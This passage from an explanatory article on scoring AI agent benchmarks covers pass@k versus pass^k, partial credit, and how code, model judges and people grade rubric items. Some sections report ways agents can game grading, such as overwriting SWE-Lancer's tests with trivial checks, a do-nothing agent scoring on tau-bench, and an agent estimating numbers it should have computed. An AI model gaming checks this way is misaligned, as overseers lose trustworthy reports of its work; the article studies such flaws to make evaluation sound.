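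| Model | Average score | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 82.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.4% | 82.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% | 82.9% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.5% | 69.3% | 40.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 44.4% | 30.7% | 5.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 164 tasks at least once and 140 every time, so on 24 tasks the outcome depended on the run. It led on pass^3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on average score. Neither lead is large. Sonnet's is one point, about as much as Opus's average on the workflow tasks varied between runs, and Opus's amounts to five tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clearer case. It matched Sonnet on pass@3 but passed 20 fewer tasks every time. (All of these models are from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably score higher.)

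Ye and colleagues then had three models repeat the workflow tasks while each call to a mock service had a 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% chance of going wrong. Faulty calls returned a too-many-requests error, returned a server error, or came back two to four seconds late. As the rate rose from 0% to 60%, pass@3 barely changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Opus 4.6 held up best. Its pass^3 fell from 70.8% to 56.5%, while its pass@3 fell only about 4 points.

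The experiment shows that a model can look dependable on pass@3 and still be unreliable for users. It doesn't show that tool errors have a special effect on consistency, because almost any loss of reliability on tasks that an agent usually passes lowers pass^3 more than pass@3. If an agent's chance of passing a task falls from 95% to 85%, pass@3 stays above 99%, but pass^3 drops from 86% to 61%.

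The scoring formula probably added to the fall. Once tools start failing, robustness is no longer automatically 1, so an agent needs more completion to reach 0.75:

| Affected tool types that recovered | Completion needed to pass |
|---|---|
| All, or no errors | 0.6875 |
| Half | 0.8125 |
| None | 0.9375 |

An agent could do the same amount of work in both conditions but pass only when the tools worked properly. Poor recovery can fairly count as a weakness, but some of the 24 points may come from a harder test rather than from less finished work.

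### Reporting two scores

Several benchmarks publish both a partial score and a completion rate. *TheAgentCompany*, the simulated software firm from 2024, combined them. Xu and colleagues gave each checkpoint points according to its importance, and someone who hadn't written the task checked that the points were consistent. The score for a task was

$$0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times \text{full completion}$$

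where full completion is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues wanted to reward progress while keeping a strong incentive to finish. The invoice run would get 0.40, half of its weighted average. An agent that lost only 1 point in 10 would get 0.45, so the last point is worth more than all the others together. The best model in their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39.3% and completed 30.3% of the tasks.

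Jang and colleagues report partial and full completion separately for *Odysseys*, their set of long web tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 met an average of 68.9% of the rubric items per task but met all of them on only 44.5% of tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 55.4% and 33.5%. On the 109 hardest tasks, Opus still met an average of 53.2% of the items but met all of them on only 12 tasks (11.0%).

With both numbers, one can work out how far agents got on the tasks they didn't finish. If $f$ is the share of tasks completed and $a$ is the average partial score, then the average on unfinished tasks is

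$$\frac{a - f}{1 - f}$$

For *TheAgentCompany*, the partial score has to be recovered from the combined formula first. The table also includes the long computer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, which average 27.25 checkpoints each:

| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed | Average partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 48.3% | 26% |
| Odysseys, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 68.9% | 44% |
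| Odysseys, GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 55.4% | 33% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completes clearly fewer tasks. It gets further on the tasks it doesn't finish, so which model ranks higher depends on how much credit unfinished tasks receive.

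### Should unfinished work earn credit?

The argument over partial credit is older than agent benchmarks. APPS, an earlier set of programming problems, measured both the share of problems a model solved and the share of tests its programs passed. The APPS paper reported the share of tests mainly because models solved so few problems that the results were noisy. Chen and colleagues, who created Codex, dropped that measure and counted only complete solutions. Under this strict rule, a rival model, GPT-Neo, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems and none of the competition ones. When a model scores zero under this rule, readers can't see whether its programs were nearly correct or far from it.

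Builders of long tasks make the same argument for partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* dropped its predecessor's pure pass-or-fail scoring as too coarse. No model in the comparison completed any of its longest tasks, which should take a person more than 163 minutes, but partial scores stayed high. A developer who saw only the completion rate could not tell whether a new version had improved on those tasks. Jang and colleagues add that partial scores give weaker models something to learn from in training.

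An average can also hide improvement. When *OSWorld 2.0* allowed one action at a time, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had nearly identical partial scores, 49.1% and 49.3%, but completion rose from 13.9% to 18.5%. The increase amounts to only about five tasks, so it may be partly luck. *OSWorld 2.0* also concludes that extra computation raises partial scores but not completion, which its own results hardly support. Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as much output per task as GPT-5.5, and scored 5.3 points higher on partial credit and 7.6 points higher on completion.

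The main objection to partial credit is that it can reward work nobody could use. One task in *TheAgentCompany* asks an agent to download a program's code, build it and start it as a server. An agent that downloads the code but gets no further still earns points, even though the server isn't running. Later studies have asked experts whether high-scoring work was usable, and the experts often said it wasn't.

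Equal partial scores can also mean different things. Jang and colleagues normally stopped agents after 100 steps, a limit that Opus 4.6 hit on 39% of tasks. When they raised the limit to 200, Opus completed many more tasks, but the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 didn't. A partial score often meant that Opus was still making progress when it was stopped, whereas Qwen's partial scores were closer to the most it could do.

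Item verdicts show where an agent fails, and a benchmark can publish them alongside an all-pass score. Supporters of partial credit often claim this benefit for the averaged score, but a 0.80 on the invoice task could mean either that the agent wrote to a disputed customer or that it forgot both the log and the summary sheet. The average is useful because it can register small improvements long before an agent finishes its first task.

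All-pass scoring comes closer to what a client wants, but only if every item is essential. It gives the same zero for a missing summary sheet, which takes a minute to fix, as for a payment demand sent to a customer who owes nothing. It also becomes stricter as rubrics get longer, since there are more items to fail and more verdicts for the grader to get wrong. This makes it hard to compare completion rates between a benchmark with 7 items per task and one with 27.

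An unfinished run is more useful when its fault is easy to find. The bookkeeper who gets the invoice run could fix it in seconds by deleting one draft, if they knew which one. Only the benchmark's grader knows that, so at work the bookkeeper has to check every draft against the dispute records, which was a good part of the original job. A score of 0.80 then overstates how much time the agent has saved.

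The completion rate is the better main score for a claim that agents can do a job unaided, preferably with pass^k to show how often the agent can repeat its success. If a rubric mixes essential and optional items, a gate on the essential items is fairer than requiring every item. Developers who want to know whether a new version is getting closer to completing the job also need the average, which requires no extra grading because both scores come from the same verdicts.

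## Should people, code or language models grade the items?

Code should grade every item that depends only on a fact a program can read, such as a total in a file or an entry in a log. Language models are now accurate enough to grade most of the rest, if people have tested them on the same kind of work. People are still the best source of correct verdicts for that test, but they are too slow and expensive to grade every run of every agent.

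| | Code | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per item | Almost nothing once someone has written the check | Usually cents | Usually dollars |
| Speed | Usually seconds | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Repeatability | The same verdict every time, unless the environment changes | High for strong models | Lower, since two careful groups can disagree on one item in ten |
| Range | Facts a program can read | Most text, code and images | Almost any work |
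| Typical errors | Rejects good work nobody planned for, or passes a shortcut | Accepts partial work, or adds requirements | Misses details in long records, or applies a personal standard |

### The case for code

*Agents' Last Exam* (June 2026) has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of digital work, built with more than 250 industry experts. Its builders reject a task if the only proposed way to score it is asking a model whether the result looks correct. Engineers must then rework the task so that the agent produces something a program can measure.

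For example, the builders would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" because a program would have nothing to check, but they would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a program can feed the same inputs to both games and compare the maps, characters and events. In another task, the agent simulates plastic flowing into a mould and reports the pressures, times and weights. Code compares each number with a hidden reference value and allows an error of 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation correctly but estimated some of the numbers instead of reading them from finished results, and scored 0.476. A person or a model might well have accepted its neat table of plausible numbers.

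A minority of the tasks produce images or video that code can't fully assess. For these, the builders ask a model narrow yes-or-no questions about specific evidence, and code adds up the answers. In one task, the agent replaces the green screen behind a bird in a video clip. Code compares the bird's outline with a reference, and a model checks that the agent edited the green screen rather than copying the clip. Builders could grade the emails in the invoice task the same way, by asking whether each one names the invoice, gives a way to pay and avoids threats, rather than whether it is suitable.

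In remarks published by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, one of the builders argues that when a model judges something truly subjective, agreement is low and the verdicts are unreliable. Checking only the output also lets agents choose their own method. On some biology tasks, agents ignored the 3D brain viewer, read the files directly from the command line and still passed.

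The drawback is that the grading method limits which work the benchmark can include. Reproducing a game takes different skills from designing one, and employers mostly pay designers for the latter. *Agents' Last Exam* covers far more fields than earlier benchmarks, but within each field it favours work with a reference answer. This is a milder form of the bias towards checkable work that Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found across 43 benchmarks. The tasks are still hard. The best agent in the June paper fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads a later leaderboard for the benchmark with 38.2%.

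### Where code goes wrong

A grading program applies its rule exactly, even when the rule is bad. Suppose an item asks how many invoices are overdue, and the answer is 14. If the program accepts only the exact reply "14", it rejects "fourteen". Changing the rule to accept any reply that contains "14" fixes nothing for "fourteen" and lets through "12, 13, 14 or 15" and "not 14".

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them grade results. They also used it to repair CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, during its development. These are some of the errors they measured in automated grading:

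| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An unchanged database counted as a correct refusal | An agent that returned nothing scored 38% |
| WebArena, website tasks | The grader ignored irrelevant text around an answer and accepted some empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests varied the numbers but not the size or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
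| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents could overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without doing any task |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | The checks relied on parts of web pages that later changed | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench | A delay command in a log counted as proof that the command had run | 32.5 points too high |

The do-nothing agent on τ-bench beat an agent built on GPT-4o. A few other airline tasks only required the reply to contain certain text from the database, so an agent that pasted in the whole database would pass those too. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this trick overstates performance by 40% in total.

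SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the files in it and, without the password, replace every test with one that checks whether 1 equals 1. The fault lay in what the agent had permission to change, so improving the tests would not have helped.

Zhu and colleagues attribute part of WebArena's error to string matching in its grading code, but the benchmark also used a model judge that nobody had validated. That judge accepted an empty reply on tasks where the right answer was "N/A".

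KernelBench shows that a test can run many times and still fail to catch a broken program. Some programs for graphics chips use a function that turns every negative number into zero. If the random test inputs all happen to be negative, a broken program that always returns zero will pass every time. Incorrect solutions passed faulty unit tests in the SWE-bench sets in much the same way.

A flaw in grading code affects every agent that triggers it, on every run, so averaging over more runs doesn't remove the error. But the flaw is easier to fix than a person's or a model's bad judgment. Once someone corrects the check, the builders can rerun it on stored results at almost no cost, with the same rule applied to every agent.

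### What tests can't see

Some requirements do not affect how a program behaves. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses both code and a model judge to grade 284 software engineering tasks. In 70 of them, the agent has to reorganize a program without changing what it does. Code reruns the project's tests to check that the program still works, and the judge checks items such as whether the agent deleted the old copies of any code it moved.

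Every model would pass 60–80% of these tasks if only the tests counted, but the pass rates on the required rubric items are roughly 15 to 40 points lower. An agent can add the new version of a function without deleting the old one. It can still pass every test because unused code doesn't affect the result, but the next programmer then has two versions to maintain.

Code works surprisingly well for grading another 90 tasks, in which the agent writes tests for an existing program. The harness runs the agent's tests on the working program, then replaces the relevant function with an empty stand-in and runs them again. Good tests should fail on the second run. On one task, GPT-5.4 tested a mail-handling function in a case where the correct result was zero. The stand-in also returned zero, so the tests still passed. A reviewer reading those tests could think them thorough and miss the problem.

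### What people add, and what they cost

In a blind comparison, an expert picks the better of two finished pieces of work without knowing which one came from a model. Professionals can recognise good work without a list of requirements, so they can reward a clear structure or a shrewd warning that is not in any rubric.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses expert graders to compare models' work with that of professionals. Its tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The paper found that the best models of the time were approaching the experts in the quality of their work.

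A preference doesn't show which requirement the weaker work missed, though, and experts have to make new comparisons for each new model. Patwardhan and colleagues also offer a public automated grader for the 220 tasks they released. How often such a grader agrees with experts should be compared with how often experts agree with each other, because when two professionals prefer different reports, no grader can agree with both.

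Peng and colleagues measured how much work it takes for people to grade rubric items. RuVerBench, their test for model judges, has 2,458 items, 1,615 about research reports and 843 about the recorded runs of coding agents. A hired team, chosen because it did best in a trial, and an internal group separately graded every item. Where the two disagreed, the researchers went back to the evidence and decided the grade.

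The labelling took about 500 person-hours, which comes to about $24,500 at $49 an hour. Each item took roughly 12 minutes and cost about $10. Grading the coding items takes especially high patience because the runs are long. An average coding run has 49,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 7,100 for an average research report, and some runs last 180 turns.

At 12 minutes an item, grading one run of every *Claw-Eval* task would take about 440 hours, and grading three runs by each of ten models would take about 13,000 hours. Using one grader per item would perhaps halve this, and many *Claw-Eval* items are simpler than those in RuVerBench, but grading would still be far too much work to repeat for every new model.

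People also make mistakes, and their accuracy depends a good deal on which people a builder chooses and how well they know the material. Measured against the final verdicts, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing, the hired team scored 94.8 on the coding items and the internal group scored 86.2. On the research reports, the hired team scored 95.4 and the internal group scored 93.6.

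### How accurate are model judges?

Peng and colleagues had 18 language models grade the same items, one item at a time. They measured each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met items it marks as met and the share of unmet items it marks as unmet.

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met items marked met}}{\text{all met items}} + \frac{\text{unmet items marked unmet}}{\text{all unmet items}}\right)$$

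Balanced accuracy is calculated for each category of item and then averaged across the categories. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because the agents had met 698 of the 843 coding items. A judge that marked every item as met would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
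| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| People, average of the two groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best model judge matched people on research reports and came within about a point of them on coding runs. The comparison slightly favours the people because, wherever the two groups agreed, their shared verdict became the official one. A mistake that both groups made therefore counts as correct for them and as an error for a model that got the item right. However, the hired team was clearly better than any model at grading coding runs. These models all date from spring 2026 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

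A small open-weight model such as Qwen3.5-27B grades reports nearly as well as the best models, but it is much worse than they are at grading coding runs. Good results on reports therefore don't show that a small judge can grade long agent records reliably.

Judges also did better on some kinds of item than others. In research reports, they did best on format and worse on reasoning and facts. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on reasoning. In coding runs, they did worst on tool use and compliance with rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0 on items about whether the agent had done the requested task, but 72.1 on items about whether it had used its tools properly. An item about tool use may require the judge to check every call in a long record, whereas the requested result often appears in one place.

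When most items are met, even a judge that scores 89.4 gives many wrong "not met" verdicts. Suppose a judge correctly marks 89.4% of met items and 89.4% of unmet ones. Of the 843 coding items, it would catch about 130 of the 145 unmet ones, but it would also reject about 74 of the 698 met ones. More than a third of its "not met" verdicts would be wrong. Anyone who uses a judge's verdicts to find an agent's weaknesses should therefore check some of the items marked "not met" before trusting those verdicts.

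### The mistakes judges make

Peng and colleagues read the wrong verdicts and found two main patterns. Judges sometimes treat partial evidence as full success. One rubric item required a table to give several facts about a study, and the judge passed a row that left some out. Judges also add requirements that aren't in the rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a suitable software filter because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary precaution.

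A judge may also replace the written rule with a more natural one. One item required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. When the agent wrote in English instead, DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as the judge, passed the run because the user had written in English.

Some of the official verdicts are also debatable. One rule required an agent to read a file before editing it. An agent created a file and then edited it without reading it. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted this because the agent already knew what it had written, but the official verdict is that the agent broke the rule. Someone who wrote such a rule to stop agents from editing files blindly might prefer Gemini's verdict.

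Language models that score similarly as judges can make different errors. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On reports, GPT-5.4 became lenient and Opus strict. The three judges' errors overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding runs. Changing the judge can therefore change which agents lose points, even if the two judges are equally accurate overall.

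The judge's instructions matter too, especially for weaker models. Telling Qwen3.5-27B to pass an item only if the evidence was explicit and complete raised its score on coding runs by 11.8 points. The same instruction lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2. So a builder who switches judges needs to test the prompt again with the new one.

### Batching and voting

A judge that grades 20 items one at a time has to read the agent's record 20 times. For an average coding run in RuVerBench, those readings add up to almost a million tokens. Grading several items in one call uses far fewer tokens, but Peng and colleagues found that it can make the verdicts unreliable.

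They tested six models on a fifth of the items. On research reports, grading four items in one call changed the scores by less than two points. On coding runs, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items. With five, Kimi K2.6 lost about 20 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35. The judge has to search a long record for several unrelated things at once, and the evidence for each may be scattered across dozens of steps.

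The exact losses are uncertain. If this smaller set had the same mix as the full one, it contained only about 29 unmet coding items, spread over four categories. One extra mistake on an unmet item could then lower a judge's score by nearly two points. A difference of three or four points might be due to chance, but losses of 20 or more are too large for that.

Another approach is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If a judge is right about an item with probability $p$ each time, the chance that a majority of three votes is right is

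$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

A majority vote of three raises the chance of a correct grade from 80% to about 90% when $p = 0.8$, but lowers it from 30% to about 22% when $p = 0.3$. Voting therefore corrects a judge's occasional errors but makes errors more likely on items the judge usually gets wrong.

In the experiment, taking the majority of three votes improved the six models' scores on coding runs by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and using more than five votes added little. On reports, the gains were about one point at most. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 0.6 points on coding runs with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. The model usually graded 19.8% of the items wrong. On those items, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of nine was never right.

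Grading items one at a time is usually a better use of money than voting. Putting three items in each call and asking three times costs about as much as asking once about each item separately. GLM-5.1 lost 19 points on coding runs when it graded three items per call, and taking three votes recovered about one of those points. If money is left over, votes from different models may help more than repeated votes from one, because the leading judges share so few of their errors.

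### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the consistency of their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, by having it grade the same 30 answers about software projects five times. It gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of 510 items, which makes it almost as repeatable as code by this measure.

But repeatability doesn't make the verdicts correct. A judge that passed everything would be perfectly repeatable, and the do-nothing flaw in τ-bench produced the same wrong result every time.

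Agreement between different judges is somewhat better evidence. Across 1,306 verdicts, the kappa between pairs of leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, much lower than the average of 0.98 between repeated runs of Opus 4.5. When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so comparing them reveals errors that a repeat test would miss. But judges can all make the same mistake, such as accepting a confident explanation that nobody has tested.

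On 200 items, the kappa between human graders and the model judges was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, so Raghavendra and colleagues chose Opus. If half the items were met, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that Opus and the human graders disagreed on about 6% of all items. When Opus graded the same items again, its verdict changed on less than 1%. The two tests used different samples, but the gap suggests that most of the disagreement with people comes from stable differences in judgment, which repeated grading by Opus would hardly reduce.

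Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to fix the version of the judge and compare only scores from the same version. This keeps the judge's bias roughly constant, which helps with ranking agents. The scores are still biased, though, and the bias may vary between agents with different writing styles.

### Combining the graders

The mixed grader in *Claw-Eval* combines code with a model judge. It uses the agent's trace, the services' logs and a snapshot of the final files, because each record can miss something. For example, if an agent in the invoice task writes and runs a small program that sends 14 emails, the trace shows the command but may not show the emails, while the mail service's log would show all 14.

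Ye and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge for most tasks. In the consultations, Claude Opus 4.6 both played the customer and judged the result, even though it was one of the models under test. This could bias the results in its favour, but its verdicts matched human scores on 94% of the items sampled from those tasks, close to the 95% across all groups.

Ye and colleagues tested whether a single model could replace this arrangement by having Gemini 3 Flash review more than 2,000 runs by five models. The judge received the whole transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the mixed grader, but not the service logs or the final snapshots.

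| Type of problem | Found by the mixed grader | Missed by the single judge | Share missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 27 | 12 | 44% | 28–63% |
| Failures to recover from errors | 118 | 15 | 13% | 8–20% |

The interval for safety is wide because there were only 27 violations. In a larger test, the judge might miss anywhere from just over a quarter of violations to nearly two thirds. It did better on recovery from errors, where the transcript usually contains an error message.

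Two people then reviewed all the evidence for each of the 27 missed cases, without knowing which grader had flagged it. They agreed with the mixed grader on all 12 safety cases and on 13 of the 15 recovery cases, which is good evidence that the missed problems were real.

The mixed grader may miss violations too. In all the disputed cases, it had reported a problem and the single judge hadn't. The reviewers also checked 50 cases in which neither grader had reported a problem, and agreed with the graders in 48 of them (96%). Both graders had apparently missed something in the other two. There may therefore be more than 27 violations, and the single judge may have missed more than 44% of them.

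The experiment also can't separate the value of extra evidence from the value of code. Ye and colleagues say that the mixed grader finds safety violations by matching the details of tool calls. The single judge was given those calls too, along with the rule in the source code, but in some cases it failed to apply the rule or excused the agent's action. They also describe violations that appeared only in the logs or final files, so no judge could have found them in the transcript. A fairer test would give the judge all three records. A stronger judge model, or a separate judge call for each rule, might also have missed fewer violations.

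Neither change would make a model the better choice for an exact rule such as "send nothing without approval". If the log records both approvals and sent emails, a few lines of code can compare the times, with no risk of excusing a violation. A model is more useful for a rule such as "don't pressure the customer", which has no exact pattern to match.

Overall agreement is a poor test of whether a judge catches rare problems. With 27 violations in 2,000 runs, a judge that never reported one would still agree with the mixed grader almost 99% of the time. A random sample of 100 runs would contain only one or two violations, too few to measure anything. A builder who wants a model to enforce a safety rule should therefore test it on a set with many violations, including planted ones, and report separately how many violations it catches and how many runs without violations it flags.

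## Does dividing success into more items make the score more reliable?

More items can make the score of a single run steadier, but they do little to steady a benchmark's average. Most of the noise in an average comes from the choice of tasks and from agents doing better on some runs than on others. Extra items also can't correct a judge that keeps making the same mistake, and under all-pass scoring they make its mistakes distort the score more.

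### Three meanings of granularity

Builders may call a rubric fine-grained because it has many items, because each item covers very little, or because graders can choose among several grades for each item. These are separate choices, as some changes to the invoice rubric show:

| What changes | Coarser version | Finer version |
|---|---|---|
| Items per task | One verdict on the whole job | Seven items |
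| Scope of each item | "Write suitable emails" | "Each email names the invoice" |
| Grade levels per item | Met or not met | 0 to 4 |

*DuMateBench* is fine-grained in two of these ways, with 11.5 criteria per task and five grade levels for each. *EverydayBench* also uses a five-point scale, but it divides tasks more coarsely, with an average of 4.3 scored components per task.

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives nearly the same result, or at least ranks the agents in the same order. It is valid if it reflects the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

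The belief that more items mean more reliability comes from educational testing, where it is true in a particular sense. If $K$ items have an average correlation of $r$ with one another, the internal consistency of their total is

$$\frac{Kr}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-item checklists. The items had an average correlation of 0.098, which gives a consistency coefficient of 0.52. Forty similar items would give 0.81. But the answer key, which contains no grading errors, also had a coefficient of 0.52. The coefficient measures how well the total score represents a wider pool of similar items, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. A longer checklist would have raised the coefficient without making the judge any more accurate.

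### Where the noise in an average comes from

Suppose a benchmark has $T$ tasks, runs the agent $R$ times on each, and grades $n$ equally weighted items per run. If someone repeated the whole evaluation, the average score would change for three reasons.

The score depends partly on which tasks the builders chose, since some tasks are easier than others. If the agent's expected score has a variance of $\sigma_{\text{task}}^2$ between tasks, averaging over $T$ tasks reduces this variance to $\sigma_{\text{task}}^2/T$. The agent's score also varies between runs of the same task, with variance $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$. With $R$ runs per task, averaging over all $TR$ runs reduces this variance to $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/(TR)$.

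Finally, the judge might have made different mistakes. Let $\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2$ be the variance of its error on one item, and $\rho$ the correlation between its errors on two items in the same run. The sum of $n$ errors contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of their average:

$$\frac{n\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

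Averaging this over all $TR$ runs and adding the other two terms gives the variance of the benchmark average:

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{TR} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}{TRn}$$

The number of items appears only in the last term, so a more detailed rubric only averages out the judge's errors. It doesn't make the tasks more typical of real work or stop the agent from misreading a due date on one run in five. If the judge's errors are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), doubling the items halves the term. If the judge tends to get several items wrong together, the term can never fall below $\rho\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2/(TR)$, however long the rubric.

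Some invented figures show the sizes involved. Say that scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 between tasks and 0.20 between runs of the same task, and that the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong, so its variance per item is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. The table gives the standard error of the average, in points out of 100:

| Design | Unrelated judge errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each, 7 items | 3.7 | 3.9 |
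| Four times the items | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Four times the runs | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Four times the tasks | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters, that the runs are independent, and that the three kinds of noise add together. It also assumes that the judge's errors average zero and are unrelated between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes similar assumptions, such as independent effects with a mean of zero, in its own breakdown of variance.

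Real judges break some of these rules. In Zhu's experiment, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. If a judge misreads the same line on every run, averaging more runs won't remove the error. Errors may also cluster when a judge grades a whole checklist in one call. *RubricEval* (2026) and the RuVerBench experiment both found this less accurate than using separate calls.

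The formula also slightly understates the benefit of long rubrics, because it holds the variation between tasks and runs fixed. With one verdict on the whole invoice job, every run scores 0 or 1. Seven items allow scores in between, so scores vary less, and they represent the job better than two items would. Zhu estimated that, 78% of the time, an error-free total on ten items would put an answer on the same side of a pass mark of five as a much wider set of similar items would. The choice of items alone would thus misplace about one answer in five, so a longer rubric can make the score on a single task considerably more reliable.

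### How much do judges and agents vary?

*EverydayBench* compared three ways of grading the same work. Its researchers took 50 finished runs and had a model judge grade each one five times by each method:

| Grading method | Average score | Typical spread between gradings |
|---|---|---|
| One overall grade from 1 to 5 | 61.0% | 4.5 points |
| The task's rubric | 66.7% | 2.6 points |
| The rubric, plus code checks and checks of the web pages the agent cited | 50.1% | 1.4 points |

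Replacing the single grade with a rubric cut the spread by about 40%, to 2.6 points. If the judge were as noisy on each component as on the overall grade, averaging 4.3 components with unrelated errors would have cut it to about 2.2 points. Under the same noise assumption, a spread of 2.6 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 between the errors. This estimate is rough because the rubric also gives the judge better instructions, and a single grade can change only in large steps. The further drop to 1.4 points came from better evidence, since the number of components stayed the same.

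The steadier methods improved accuracy less than they improved consistency. The researchers planted 472 faults, such as a changed price or a citation of the wrong page. The judge caught 80.7% of them with the single grade, 83.1% with the rubric and 90.7% with the full method. It caught fewer of the changed values with the rubric alone than with the single grade (67.5% against 74.2%).

Over a whole benchmark, even the noisiest of these methods gives a fairly steady average score. A spread of 4.5 points per run shrinks to about half a point when averaged over the 77 tasks in *EverydayBench*. When the researchers graded all of one agent's runs five times with the full method, the average ranged only from 85.5% to 86.3%. *PPT-Eval* also found very little variation when it regraded the same PowerPoint runs five times.

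Scores also vary with the choice of tasks and from run to run. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on *EverydayBench*, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks, or 54.5%. With one run per task, that pass rate has a standard error of about 5.7 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5, in fifth place, passed only five fewer tasks, a difference of 6.5 points. Grading the same runs again would do little to show which of these agents is better.

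An agent's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a business-software benchmark, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same agent five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100 in the overall index, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed on some runs and failed on others. About 60% of the variance in the index came from formal checks of whether the agent had finished the job.

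The largest of these studies, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, where tests rather than a model judge decide every result. The agents were built from three models and two harnesses, and each configuration ran every task ten times. The same configuration's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst run. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should in theory make its output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

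In these results, one agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. For a pass-or-fail score, the total variance per task is $0.344 \times 0.656 = 0.226$. The variance between runs accounts for about $500 \times 0.015^2 = 0.113$ of this, or half. The formula then gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for a single run. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 1.6, but more runs could never bring it below 1.5, because the 500 tasks stay the same.

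### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents do the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, and much of the effect of difficulty cancels out when the scores are compared. The remaining noise comes from chance in each run and from variation, from task to task, in how much better one agent is than the other. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the noise from runs usually exceeded the noise from tasks.

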